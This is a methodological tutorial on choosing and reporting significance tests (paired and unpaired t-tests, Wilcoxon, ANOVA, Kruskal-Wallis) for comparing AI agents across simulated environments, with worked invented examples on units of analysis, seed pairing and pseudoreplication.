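# Significance tests for comparing AI agents across simulated environments: choosing and reporting ANOVA, Kruskal-Wallis, paired t-tests and Wilcoxon signed-rank tests

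## The comparison problem and the basic ideas of significance testing

A significance test compares an observed difference with the differences that chance alone would produce. When researchers run two or more AI agents in the same simulated environments and one scores higher on average, they can use a test to judge whether run-to-run variation could account for the lead. The common choices are analysis of variance (ANOVA), the Kruskal-Wallis test, the paired t-test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. Kruskal-Wallis and the basic form of ANOVA assume that the scores come from separate, unrelated runs, while the paired t-test and the Wilcoxon test need paired scores.

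The basic ideas of significance testing date from the 1920s and 1930s. Ronald Fisher treated the p-value as a measure of evidence in a single experiment, whereas Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson wanted a decision rule with a known error rate over many experiments. Researchers now combine the two approaches, and Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, attribute much of the confusion about p-values to this combination.

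### Agents, environments, runs and seeds

Here, an agent is the system under evaluation. It may be a learned policy (a rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action from what it observes), a training algorithm, or a language model with tools. For a language model, the score measures the model together with the program around it, which Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the "harness". An environment is one simulated world, game, level or task. A run is one execution of an agent in an environment, or one training followed by an evaluation, and it yields one score, such as points earned or the share of attempts that succeed. Usage varies, and *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) reserves "agent" for the individual that a single training produces and calls the process that produces it an algorithm.

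Two runs of one agent rarely give the same score. Patterson and colleagues name two main sources of variation for agents that learn: the random numbers that initialise the network, and the stream of experience each agent then has. Both usually depend on a seed, the number a computer uses to generate its random draws. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained small networks to pick up a red ball in a grid world of 7 by 7 cells. The training seed fixed the initial weights, the order of the training maps and the random draws behind the network's actions during training, and repeating a seed reproduced the final weights bit for bit. Across 30 seeds, the success rate of a network with memory on the test maps varied considerably, with an average of 84.0% and a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 8.7 percentage points.

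Part of that spread comes from evaluation rather than training. When Reveron-Fonseca reran the trained networks with new random draws, evaluation noise accounted for 16% of the variance between seeds for the network with memory and 37% for one without.

Some of the variation comes from rare runs with very different results. Patterson and colleagues found that DQN, a standard learning algorithm, did very badly in about 5% of its runs on a navigation task called PuddleWorld. At that rate, a sample of ten runs has about a 60% chance of including none of these failures, which would make the algorithm look better and more consistent than it is.

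Agents built on language models vary from run to run even without further training. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran twelve configurations of coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The gap persisted at temperature 0, where a model should always pick its most probable next token (word fragment), because rounding and batching in the software that serves the model still differ between runs. In one case, two runs wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning before one went on to "search for" a piece of code and the other to "check" the source. Only the second fixed the bug. Hardware also affects scores. Anthropic measured a gap of 6 points on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0 between its most and least generous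 allocations of computing resources.

Setting a seed may do little to make runs repeatable when an agent relies on a hosted model. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, gave each run a seed number that the code never read. They ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on one task, which was to improve a program that predicts flight delays. The standard deviation within a typical pairing was 0.0107 on their accuracy scale, larger than the 0.0095 difference between the best and worst pairings' averages. When they compared two pairings that used the same model by averaging three runs of each, the weaker pairing came out ahead in 28 to 44% of all possible draws.

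### A running example

The data below are invented. Three agents each attempt ten environments, and each score is the mean of 20 runs, on a scale from 0 to 100. Agent A is the baseline, and B and C are candidates to replace it.

| Environment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (baseline) | 12 | 25 | 31 | 44 | 52 | 58 | 67 | 73 | 81 | 90 | 53.3 |
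| B | 15 | 30 | 30 | 50 | 56 | 67 | 69 | 80 | 89 | 100 | 58.6 |
| C | 16 | 31 | 32 | 47 | 57 | 60 | 74 | 43 | 90 | 98 | 54.8 |

B leads A by 5.3 points on average and loses only in environment 3, by one point. C also beats A in nine environments, by an average of 5 points, but in environment 8 it scores 43 against A's 73, which reduces its overall lead to 1.5 points. Whether C is an improvement depends on whether one cares about the usual case or about the average, large failures included. Tests differ greatly in how much weight they give to environment 8.

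Real comparisons often have this layout. *DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of scientific problems, scores agents on 65 tasks with five trials each, averages the trials for each task, and compares agents by the difference in their averages on each task.

### The vocabulary of a test

The null hypothesis is that no real difference exists, for instance that A and B would have the same average score if the researcher could test them indefinitely. The alternative hypothesis is that their averages differ or, in a one-sided version, that B's is higher.

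The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if the null hypothesis and all the test's other assumptions were true. Suppose that A and B are equally good, so that each is equally likely to win in any environment, and the ten results are like ten tosses of a fair coin. There are 1,024 equally likely sequences of results. B wins nine or more times in 11 of them, and A does so in another 11, so the p-value for B's nine wins is 22/1,024, or about 0.021. This is the sign test. It counts wins and ignores their size, so C has the same p-value against A. The tests that follow use more of the information in the scores.

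The significance level is the cut-off, usually 0.05, below which a p-value leads the researcher to reject the null hypothesis and call a difference statistically significant. It is easy to confuse with the p-value itself, but Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that the cut-off is part of the design and should be set before the data are collected, whereas the p-value is a result.

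A false positive is concluding that one agent is better than another when the two are equally good. If the assumptions of the test hold, a significance level of 0.05 leads to this error in about one in twenty comparisons of equally good agents. A false negative is failing to detect a difference when one agent is better.

Power is the probability of detecting a real difference of a given size, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. It rises with the number of observations and falls as the difference shrinks, so halving the difference means about four times as many observations are needed for the same power. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, detecting a 2-point improvement with 80% power takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. In Reveron-Fonseca's grid world, a gap of 20 points needs 3 seeds, one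 of 10 points needs 11, and one of 5 points needs 43.

An effect size measures how large a difference is. The simplest one for B against A is the difference itself, 5.3 points. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2019) also defines a relative effect size, the difference divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The scores of A and B have a standard deviation of about 27 points across the ten environments, so the relative effect size is about 0.2. That looks small mainly because the environments differ so much in difficulty, and comparing the agents within each environment removes that source of variation.

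### What a p-value does not say

The p-value of 0.021 was calculated by assuming that A and B are equally good, so it cannot mean that there is a 2.1% probability that they are. Reading it as the probability that chance alone produced B's lead is the same mistake in other words. *The ASA Statement on p values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), written for the American Statistical Association, lists both among the things that p-values do not measure.

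These errors are very common, including among people who teach the subject. Lytsy and colleagues reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants in all. In one of those studies, 80% of methodology instructors accepted at least one of six false statements about a significant t-test.

A large p-value does not show that two agents are equal. The experiment may have been too small to detect a difference, which is the likelier explanation with three or four runs per agent. A difference can also have a small p-value without being important. Reveron-Fonseca compared the network with memory to a memory-free network that had a clock, and found that the network with memory led by 3.3 points (p = 0.041 after correction for several tests). The experiment's plan set a minimum lead of 15 points for crediting memory, so the hypothesis counted as unsupported despite the significant result. Few agent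 papers fix such a threshold in advance, though it is easy to do.

Greenland and colleagues stress that a p-value tests every assumption behind it at once. If a researcher tries eight versions of agent B and reports only the best, the p-value may be small because of that selection rather than because of the agent.

### Which test belongs where

The choice of test depends partly on how many agents the experiment compares and whether their scores are independent or matched. Scores are matched when every agent faces the same environments or seeds, as in the running example, and independent when they come from unrelated runs. For each combination, there is usually a mean-based test and a rank-based test. The exact p-values of the mean-based test assume that errors are normally distributed (bell-shaped), while the rank-based test replaces scores or differences with their ranks.

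| | Independent scores | Matched scores |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents | Welch's t-test; Mann-Whitney test | Paired t-test; Wilcoxon signed-rank test |
| Three or more agents | One-way ANOVA; Kruskal-Wallis test | Repeated-measures ANOVA; Friedman test |

In each cell the mean-based test comes first. Their roles are as follows.

- Welch's t-test compares the means of two agents without assuming that their scores are equally spread out.
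- The Mann-Whitney test compares two agents by pooling their scores and ranking them.
- The paired t-test checks whether the average of the paired differences (one agent's score minus the other's in the same environment) is zero.
- The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the paired differences by size and checks whether they lean to one side of zero.
- One-way ANOVA checks whether any of several means differ.
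- The Kruskal-Wallis test does the corresponding job on ranks.
- Repeated-measures ANOVA checks whether any of several means differ after allowing for how hard each environment is.
- The Friedman test ranks the agents within each environment and checks whether any of them tends to rank higher.

The Mann-Whitney test is also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which is easy to confuse with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for paired scores. A paper that reports only "a Wilcoxon test" therefore doesn't show whether it treated the scores as paired.

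Published comparisons use different tests. *From Controlled to the Wild*, a 2026 paper on agents that probe computer systems for security holes, recommends Welch's t-test as the default for comparing two variants, always reported with an effect size. *The Latent Bridge* (2026), on game-playing agents, uses Welch's test when both sets of scores vary and look roughly normal, and Mann-Whitney when one agent scores the same every time. If neither agent's score varies, it gives no p-value. *SciLENS* (2026) has two systems answer the same test items, so it applies the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to the matched scores.

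It is not always obvious whether runs should be treated as paired or unpaired. Colas and colleagues treat the runs of two learning algorithms as unpaired, while *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) gives competing policies the same seeds and compares them seed by seed. Pairing makes the comparison more precise when seeds that produce good results for one policy tend to do the same for the other.

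The table covers only some of the decisions a researcher has to make, and these are best made in order. The first is the unit of analysis, meaning what counts as one independent observation. In the running example it is the environment, so each agent has ten observations, not 200. The right unit depends on what the researcher wants to claim. NIST's *New Report*, from the US standards institute, distinguishes performance on a fixed benchmark from performance on the wider population of similar questions. The researcher then establishes whether the scores are matched and how many agents there are, which together determine the cell of the table. The distribution of the scores, or of the paired differences, determines whether to use the mean-based or the rank-based test in that cell, though values like C's collapse in environment 8 make this hard to decide. Next, the researcher chooses a one-sided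 or two-sided alternative and counts the comparisons, since three agents already make three pairs and each pair adds another chance of a false positive. Both of these should be planned before anyone has seen a score. Finally, the report has to state all these decisions, because a reader cannot recover them from a p-value.

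## Deciding what counts as one observation and whether scores are matched

The precision of an average depends on how many independent observations went into it. In a simulation, a researcher can easily collect thousands of scores by adding episodes, seeds or copies of an agent. Whether those scores count as separate observations depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

### The claim fixes the unit

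Suppose a researcher trains one policy with a new algorithm and one with an old algorithm, then runs each for 1,000 episodes in the same maze. The episodes measure those two policies precisely, but they provide only one observation of each algorithm, because a second training run could have produced a very different policy. However many policies the researcher trains, results from one maze are weak evidence about mazes in general.

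| Claim | Unit of analysis | What to average first |
|---|---|---|
| This trained policy is better in this environment | Evaluation episode | Nothing |
| This algorithm is better in this environment | Training run | Episodes within each training run |
| This agent is better across environments like these | Environment | Runs within each environment |

A language model with tools usually arrives already trained. For such an agent, a claim about one environment makes the separate attempt the unit.

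*An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) applies this rule to agents that write simulation programs. The evaluation ran each submitted program with 100 random seeds on every held-out session, which produced 900 or 1,000 simulated trajectories per portion of the data. Because all of those seeds run the same program, the study counts each agent run, not each seed, as one observation.

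A claim about environments in general also needs a wider margin of error than a claim about particular ones. Researchers usually report that margin as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it contains the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. NIST computed confidence intervals for language models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. The intervals for performance on similar questions in general were wider than those for the fixed set, because they also account for variation in which questions the benchmark includes. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population of questions.

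Repeated runs add less information the more closely their results resemble each other. *Unsatz* (2026), a benchmark of scientific discovery, ran two of its agents three times on each of 80 worlds. When an agent solved a world the first time, it solved it again in 70% of further episodes, compared with only 6% when it failed the first time. With both agents pooled, that implies a correlation of roughly 0.65 between episodes on the same world.

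With *m* episodes per environment and a correlation *r* between them, a standard formula gives the variance of the overall average as 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times what it would be if all the episodes were independent. For three episodes per environment and a correlation of 0.65, the factor is 2.3, so an agent's 240 episodes provide as much evidence about environments of this kind as about 100 independent ones.

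### Two hundred runs are not two hundred pairs

In the running example, A and B each have 20 runs in each of ten environments. A tempting analysis pairs A's first run with B's first run, the second with the second and so on, and uses the 200 differences. The table gives only averages, so suppose that the variance between an agent's runs in one environment averages 25 (a standard deviation of 5 points). The 200 differences would then have a standard deviation of about 7.6. Dividing by the square root of 200 gives a standard error of 0.54 for B's average lead of 5.3 points. The t-statistic, the average difference divided by its standard error, would be 9.8.

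Averaging the runs first leaves ten differences, one per environment. Their standard error is 1.08, twice as large, and t is 4.9.

The two answers differ because B's true lead varies between environments. The ten differences have a variance of 11.6. Noise between runs accounts for only 2.5 of this (25/20 for each agent), so about 9.1 comes from B's lead being much larger in some environments than in others. More runs cannot average that part away, because it depends on which ten environments the researcher picked. Even with unlimited runs in each environment, the standard error would fall only from 1.08 to 0.95. Adding ten more environments with 20 runs each would reduce it to about 0.76.

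Counting repeated measurements of one unit as separate units is called pseudoreplication, and it produces false positives. If B had no average advantage across the wider population of environments, but its lead varied between environments as much as it does here, the analysis of 200 pairs would report a significant difference in about a third of experiments instead of one in twenty. The error is easiest to see with deterministic agents, whose 20 runs in an environment would all give the same score. The 200 pairs would be 20 copies of the same ten pairs, yet t would rise from 4.9 to 23.

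The smaller standard error is legitimate if the researcher claims only that B beats A in these ten environments. The choice of environments is then no longer a source of uncertainty, and the run is the unit of observation. Comparing runs within each environment gives a standard error of 0.50.

Averaging also discards information, such as how many runs each environment had and how much they varied. A mixed model keeps it, by describing every score as a sum:

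score = agent's average + difficulty of the environment + agent's particular strength or weakness there + run noise

The model treats every part of a score except the agent's average as a random draw and estimates how much each part varies. It is easy to leave out the term for an agent's particular strength or weakness in a given environment, but the model then treats the runs as independent evidence about the difference between agents. When every environment has the same number of runs, a model that includes the term gives the same t of 4.9 as a test on the ten averages. The model is mainly worth the extra work when the numbers of runs are unequal, or when each run ends in success or failure and a normally distributed error makes little sense.

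NIST recommends a generalized linear mixed model for right-or-wrong answers. It needs more assumptions than simple averaging, but it separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In one comparison, language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but the table questions differed more from one another. Repeating a table question would therefore add relatively little information, and a new question would add more.

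### Why matching helps

After averaging, the example has ten matched scores for each agent. Let *X* be B's score in an environment and *Y* be A's, and let *x* and *y* be how far each score lies from that agent's own average. The difference *X* − *Y* then lies *x* − *y* from its average, and

(*x* − *y*)² = *x*² + *y*² − 2*xy*

Averaging both sides over all environments gives the variance of the difference:

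Var(*X* − *Y*) = Var(*X*) + Var(*Y*) − 2Cov(*X*, *Y*)

The covariance, Cov(*X*, *Y*), is the average of *xy*. It is positive when environments that are easy for one agent are also easy for the other, and it is zero when the scores are independent.

In the example, B's scores have a variance of 765.8, A's have a variance of 644.9, and the covariance is 699.6. The variance of the difference is 765.8 + 644.9 − 1,399.2, or about 11.6. Without the covariance term, it would be 1,410.7. Almost all the variance in the table comes from the environments' difficulty, which affects both agents alike and cancels in the subtraction.

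| | Treated as unmatched (Welch) | Treated as matched (paired) |
|---|---|---|
| B's average lead | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Standard error | 11.9 | 1.08 |
| t | 0.45 | 4.93 |
| p, two-sided | about 0.66 | about 0.0008 |
| 95% confidence interval | −19.7 to 30.3 | 2.9 to 7.7 |

Both columns use the same 20 numbers. Both agents ran in the same ten environments, so B's lead of 5.3 points can't be due to easier environments. Welch's test would be right if the researcher had tried A in ten environments and B in ten different ones. B could then easily have led by 5.3 points because its environments were easier, and matching the precision of the paired analysis would take about 1,200 environments per agent.

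Pairing leaves fewer degrees of freedom (roughly, independent pieces of information) for estimating the variance, so a paired test needs a larger t for significance. Ten pairs have 9 degrees of freedom, while two separate groups of ten have up to 18. If the agents' scores are uncorrelated, the standard error is the same on average either way, and the paired interval is about 8% wider. This disadvantage is far greater in small experiments. The last column below shows how strong the correlation must be to offset it, if both agents' scores are equally spread out.

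| Scores per agent | Critical t, unpaired | Critical t, paired | Break-even correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.78 | 4.30 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 2.31 | 2.78 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 2.10 | 2.26 | 0.14 |
| 22 | 2.02 | 2.08 | 0.06 |

A negative correlation between the two agents' scores makes the difference more variable than it would be if the agents were tested in separate environments. The correlation is negative if the features that help one agent hurt the other, for instance when some levels reward speed and others reward caution. At a correlation of −0.5, the variance of the difference is one and a half times as large and the standard error is 22% larger.

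The design of the experiment determines whether to use a paired test, and the correlation only determines how much the pairing helps. A negative correlation is therefore not a reason to switch to Welch's test, because the scores are still matched. Welch's test would ignore the extra variance and produce too many false positives. With a positive correlation, it misses real differences, as in the example.

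### When a shared seed makes a pair

Environments are easy to match. Seeds are more difficult, because two agents can use the same seed number and have nothing else in common.

Colas and colleagues treat runs as unpaired and give each run its own seed. Patterson and colleagues recommend paired comparisons. A seed may put an agent in a difficult starting state that affects everything it learns afterwards, but if both agents start there, the difference between them is still informative. In their example, which compares the algorithms DQN and EQRC on the Mountain Car task, the two learning curves are nearly indistinguishable early in training, but a plot of the difference between them is clearer.

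The advice conflicts less than it seems to. If every run has its own seed, there are no pairs, so an unpaired test is correct. Whether it is worth reusing seeds to create pairs depends on how much correlation a shared seed produces.

*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, by Udit Sharma, measured the correlation between paired results in a simulated economy called TaxAI, where a government learns a tax policy while 100 households learn how much to work and save. Sharma compared governments that could also pay a universal basic income with governments that could not, under three objectives: raising GDP, reducing inequality, and a mixture of the two. Each comparison ran both kinds of government on the same 22 seeds, for a total of 44 runs. The correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99 for GDP and the wealth Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality.

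Under the mixed objective, basic income lowered the wealth Gini by 0.039. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and from −0.097 to 0.018 without it, so only the paired interval excluded zero. Judging by the widths of the intervals, an unpaired experiment would need about twenty times as many runs to be equally precise. Pairing helped less when the government aimed only at GDP, where the correlation for the wealth Gini was lower, at 0.68. It made the interval about 40% narrower, but the interval still included zero.

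Sharma suggests that learning settles into one of a few broad tax regimes, that the seed largely determines which one, and that basic income only adjusts the policy within it. Consistent with this, policies trained from the same seed led to much more similar GDP than policies trained from different seeds, though the similarity was weaker for inequality. These correlations may be unusually high because the two governments used the same learning algorithm and settings and differed by a single policy instrument. Two unrelated algorithms may use their random numbers for different purposes, in which case their results would be only weakly correlated even with a shared seed. Sharma acknowledges this limit, and the study covers only one simulator.

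When the correlation is zero, pairing doesn't increase the variance, but the paired test still has fewer degrees of freedom than the unpaired test. Sharma therefore overstates the case for pairing by writing that nothing is lost. The loss hardly matters with 22 seeds, but it matters a great deal with three, which is a common number in expensive experiments.

Two agents run with the same seed may still face different conditions. A random number generator produces a fixed sequence, and each part of a program that needs a random number takes the next one. Patterson and colleagues describe two versions of an agent in PuddleWorld, one of which has an extra part in its network for predicting what will happen next. If a single seed controls the whole program, setting the larger network's initial weights uses more numbers. The environment then draws the starting position from a different point in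 the sequence, so the two agents start in different places. Giving the agent and the environment separate generators with separate seeds ensures that both versions start in the same place, whatever the size of their networks.

Two runs with the same seed can still produce different random events later on. Suppose a game draws a random number whenever an agent opens a chest. If one agent opens an extra chest, every later draw in its run shifts, and the two agents no longer face the same random events. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they simulate an outbreak with and without a vaccine. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, point out that reusing a seed works only if each position in the random sequence is used for the same event in both simulations. They propose calculating each random number from a label for its event, such as a particular person's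 exposure on a particular day, so that other events don't change it.

*Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) reports that such alignment reduced the number of disease simulations needed for a given standard error by up to four orders of magnitude. However, researchers may have to rebuild an existing simulator to achieve this, and alignment matters less when the effect is large enough to see without it.

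Runs of an agent built on a language model can diverge even with the same seed, so researchers can usually match only the environment. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs often diverge within the first few percent of the tokens. Both agents can still start with the same map, files or instructions, and their scores from each shared starting point can be paired.

If the random streams are no longer synchronized at all, a paired test is still valid but loses degrees of freedom. Pairing by seed is a reasonable default when the environment has its own generator and there are ten or more seeds. With three to five seeds and two very different algorithms, separate seeds and an unpaired test are probably better. The researcher should choose the test before running the experiment, because choosing after seeing the results of both tests makes a false positive more likely.

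### Two published designs

*Endpoint Replay* (Panahi, Ashrafi, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that lets a learning agent manage with a much smaller memory of past experience. The team ran each algorithm in 12 Atari games with 10 seeds per game and paired the runs by game and seed, giving 120 pairs. Three of the four people who wrote the guide that recommends paired comparisons also worked on this paper. The new method beat an ordinary memory of the same size in 82 pairs when both stored 100,000 steps, and in 80 when both stored 20,000. One-sided sign tests give p-values of about 0.00004 and 0.0002.

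For a claim about these 12 games, treating the 120 pairs as observations is defensible, and the paper's summary covers only those games. For a claim about Atari games in general, the game is the unit and there are 12 observations. The total of 82 wins is compatible with very different results by game. If the method won six or seven of the ten pairs in every game, it came out ahead in all 12, and a one-sided sign test on the games would give p = 0.0002. If it won every pair in eight games and almost none in the other four, the same test would give p = 0.19. Panahi and colleagues plot each seed in each game, so readers can count the wins by game.

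The shared seeds probably do little to match the scores here. The game is the same in every run regardless of seed, and the experiment used "sticky actions", where a quarter of the time the simulator repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out its new choice. Two agents that choose differently will soon be in different situations, even if the simulator repeats actions at the same moments.

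A more serious problem arises when the supposed observations affect one another. *AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an artificial society whose inhabitants, all run by language models, work, trade and study. In controlled experiments, the paper compares its full planning system with two simplified versions. Each version ran 80 inhabitants, and a Mann-Whitney test compared the 80 individual results for one version with the 80 for another. In one task, inhabitants with the full system reached an average education score of 20.90, against 6.39 for those with a version that could follow only one line of planning at a time (p < 0.00000001).

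That calculation requires the 80 inhabitants to be independent, as if each had lived in a separate copy of the world. Fan and colleagues don't state how many worlds there were, but their description suggests that the inhabitants shared one. Prices respond to every trade, so one inhabitant's purchases raise the price of those goods for the others. Access to better jobs depends on an inhabitant's education relative to everyone else's. Fan and colleagues also explain that some plans in these experiments fail because the "shared world" changes before the inhabitants can carry them out. They name replication across seeds as a next step.

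If each version had only one world, the experiment has one observation per version, and no test can separate the effect of the planning system from chance differences between the worlds. By the formula given earlier, even a correlation of 0.05 among 80 inhabitants makes the variance of their average almost five times as large as it would be if they were independent. Nobody can estimate that correlation from one world per version, because all the inhabitants of a world share whatever made it unusual.

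The education result may well hold despite this objection, because the gap is very large and inhabitants can study on their own without spending money. Differences in wealth are more doubtful, since everyone in a world buys and sells at the same prices. Running each version in several separate worlds and taking one average from each world would give a sound basis for a test.

Comparisons that share an agent are also not independent, because A against B and A against C both depend on A's score. This matters when researchers compare every pair of agents on a leaderboard. Huang (2026), in *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size*, examined all 8,911 pairs of 134 entries on SWE-bench Verified. In 15.9% of the pairs, the two scores were within five percentage points of each other. Treating the pairs as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 15.2% to 16.7% for this figure. Methods that allow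 for the shared entries gave intervals 2.4 to 2.9 times as wide, assuming the 134 entries were independent draws from a population of possible agents.

The real leaderboard cannot show which intervals are right because nobody knows the true figure for that population, so Huang also worked through an artificial case with a known answer. With 40 entries and 780 pairs, the 95% interval contained the true value only 31% of the time. With 160 entries and 12,720 pairs, it did so 16% of the time. The interval did worse with more entries because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of entries, so the interval narrows faster than the added evidence justifies. When Huang replaced the overlapping pairs with the same number of independent ones, the interval contained the true value 95% of the time.

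A plain description of the leaderboard treats both the entries and the tasks as fixed, so 15.9% is the correct figure and needs no interval. An interval becomes meaningful once the researcher says what could have been different, such as the tasks, the agents or both. Its width should then depend on how many of them there are.

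## Comparing several agents on independent runs: analysis of variance and the Kruskal-Wallis test

If three agents are equally good and a researcher tests each of the three pairs at the 0.05 level, the chance of at least one false positive is roughly 12%. An omnibus test avoids this by checking once whether any agents differ. One-way ANOVA and the Kruskal-Wallis test do this for three or more agents when runs are not matched across agents.

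### Which experiments qualify

Kruskal and Wallis (1952), in *Use of Ranks in One-Criterion Variance Analysis*, introduced their test with invented data on three machines that make bottle caps. Only one machine operates on any given day, so the twelve daily output figures are independent. If all three machines had operated every day, the figures would have been matched by day, and a bad batch of metal could have slowed all of them at once.

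For agents, the equivalent is a single environment in which each algorithm trains several times with its own seeds. Sharing one environment doesn't make the scores correlated, because it is the same for every run, but sharing several can, because scores may rise and fall together from one environment to the next.

*AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) has a design that suits ANOVA. Four language-model agents debated each other under five experimental conditions, with 20 separate sessions per condition. The sessions produced 4,000 messages, but the ANOVAs for message length and sentiment used the 100 sessions as observations. Messages within a debate respond to one another, so treating them as independent observations would have been pseudoreplication.

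Runs that share seeds are a borderline case between independent and paired data. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Eavesdropping in BB84 Quantum Key Distribution* (2026) trained every agent with the same five seeds but compared agents with the Mann-Whitney test, which treats the runs as independent. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) paired runs that had the same seed. The effect of this choice depends on how strongly scores from the same seed are correlated.

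### The F statistic

The following scores are invented. Three agents, J, K and L, each train five times in one environment, with a different seed for every run.

| Agent | Scores | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 10, 12, 13, 15, 20 | 14 | 14.5 |
| K | 14, 16, 18, 19, 23 | 18 | 11.5 |
| L | 21, 22, 25, 27, 30 | 25 | 13.5 |

ANOVA estimates the variance between runs in two ways and compares the estimates. The direct estimate comes from the spread of each agent's scores around that agent's own mean. Averaging the three agents' variances gives 13.17.

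The other estimate comes from the agents' means. If the agents are equally good, their means differ only because of noise, and the mean of five runs has one fifth of the variance of a single run. Multiplying the variance of the three means by five should then give roughly the variance of a single run. The means 14, 18 and 25 have a variance of 31, so this estimate is 5 × 31 = 155.

F is the ratio of the two estimates, 155/13.17, or 11.77. It should be near 1 if the agents are equally good, and larger if real differences push the means apart. With *g* agents, *N* runs in total, *n*ᵢ runs for agent *i*, and a mean *x̄*ᵢ and variance *s*ᵢ² for that agent, the general formula is

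F = [Σ *n*ᵢ(*x̄*ᵢ − *x̄*)² / (*g* − 1)] ÷ [Σ (*n*ᵢ − 1)*s*ᵢ² / (*N* − *g*)]

where *x̄* is the mean of all the runs. The two divisors are the degrees of freedom. Three deviations from a common mean must add up to zero, so only two of them are free to vary. Likewise, each agent's five scores contribute four free deviations, which makes 12. Researchers write the result as F(2,12) = 11.77, and the p-value is about 0.0015.

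The sums in the formula also give an effect size. The numerator's sum is 310 and the denominator's is 158, so differences between agents account for 310/468 of the total variation, or 66%. This share, called eta squared, tends to be too high in small experiments. Three equally good agents with five runs each would have an average eta squared of 14%. A corrected version, omega squared, is 59% here.

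With two agents, F is the square of the t-statistic from an unpaired t-test that assumes equal variances, and the p-values are identical.

### The Kruskal-Wallis H

The Kruskal-Wallis test starts by pooling all 15 scores and ranking them from lowest to highest.

| Agent | Ranks | Rank sum | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 1, 2, 3, 5, 9 | 20 | 4.0 |
| K | 4, 6, 7, 8, 12 | 37 | 7.4 |
| L | 10, 11, 13, 14, 15 | 63 | 12.6 |

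If the agents were equally good, each mean rank would be close to the overall average of 8. The H statistic measures how far they stray from it. With *R*ᵢ for the rank sum of agent *i*,

H = 12 / [*N*(*N* + 1)] × Σ(*R*ᵢ²/*n*ᵢ) − 3(*N* + 1)

For these data, H = (12/240) × (20² + 37² + 63²)/5 − 48 = 57.38 − 48 = 9.38.

Kruskal (1952), in *A Nonparametric test for the Several Sample Problem*, describes the test as an ordinary F-ratio calculated on ranks, although the formula for H looks different from the one for F. Differences between agents account for 67% of the variation in the ranks, and H is that share multiplied by *N* − 1 = 14.

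When the agents are equally good and the samples are fairly large, H approximately follows a chi-square distribution with *g* − 1 degrees of freedom. For H = 9.38 and 2 degrees of freedom, this approximation gives p = 0.009. There are 756,756 ways to divide 15 ranks among three agents with five runs each, all equally likely under the null hypothesis, and 2,208 of them give an H of at least 9.38, so the exact p-value is 0.003.

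The chi-square approximation is good around p = 0.05 but overstates small p-values when there are few runs. For three agents with five runs each, Kruskal and Wallis's tables give a true probability of 0.009 for H = 8.00, about half the chi-square figure. With three runs each, H cannot exceed 7.2, which it reaches when the agents' scores do not overlap at all. The exact p-value for that maximum is 0.004, but the approximation gives 0.027, so a researcher who relies on it could never report p < 0.01. SciPy, a widely used Python library, uses the chi-square approximation in its standard Kruskal-Wallis function.

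Tied scores each get the average of the ranks they occupy. Ties reduce the variance of the ranks, and to allow for this the researcher divides H by

1 − Σ(*t*³ − *t*) / (*N*³ − *N*)

where *t* is the number of runs in each group of tied scores. If L's lowest score had been 20, equal to J's highest, both runs would have received rank 9.5. H would have been 8.955 before the correction and 8.971 after it, a trivial change. The correction is important when many agents reach a ceiling. If ten of the 15 runs had achieved a perfect score, the divisor would have been 0.71, and the corrected H would have been 42% larger than the uncorrected one.

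Ranks also limit the influence of extreme scores. If L's best run had scored 300 instead of 30, H would still be 9.38, but F would have fallen from 11.77 to 1.30 (p = 0.31). The higher score would have weakened the ANOVA evidence for a difference, because one extreme score inflates the variance within agents more than the variance between them.

### The two null hypotheses

The null hypothesis of ANOVA is that all agents have the same mean score over an unlimited number of runs. *Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (2025) writes this for three experimental conditions as μ_C1 = μ_C2 = μ_C3. The p-value also depends on the assumptions that runs are independent, scores are normally distributed around each agent's mean, and the variance is the same for every agent.

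The Kruskal-Wallis test has a broader null hypothesis, that all the agents' scores come from identical distributions. A small p-value is evidence against this, but it doesn't show whether the distributions differ in average, spread or shape. Kruskal and Wallis point out that H mainly detects a tendency for one agent's scores to be higher or lower than scores drawn at random from the whole pool.

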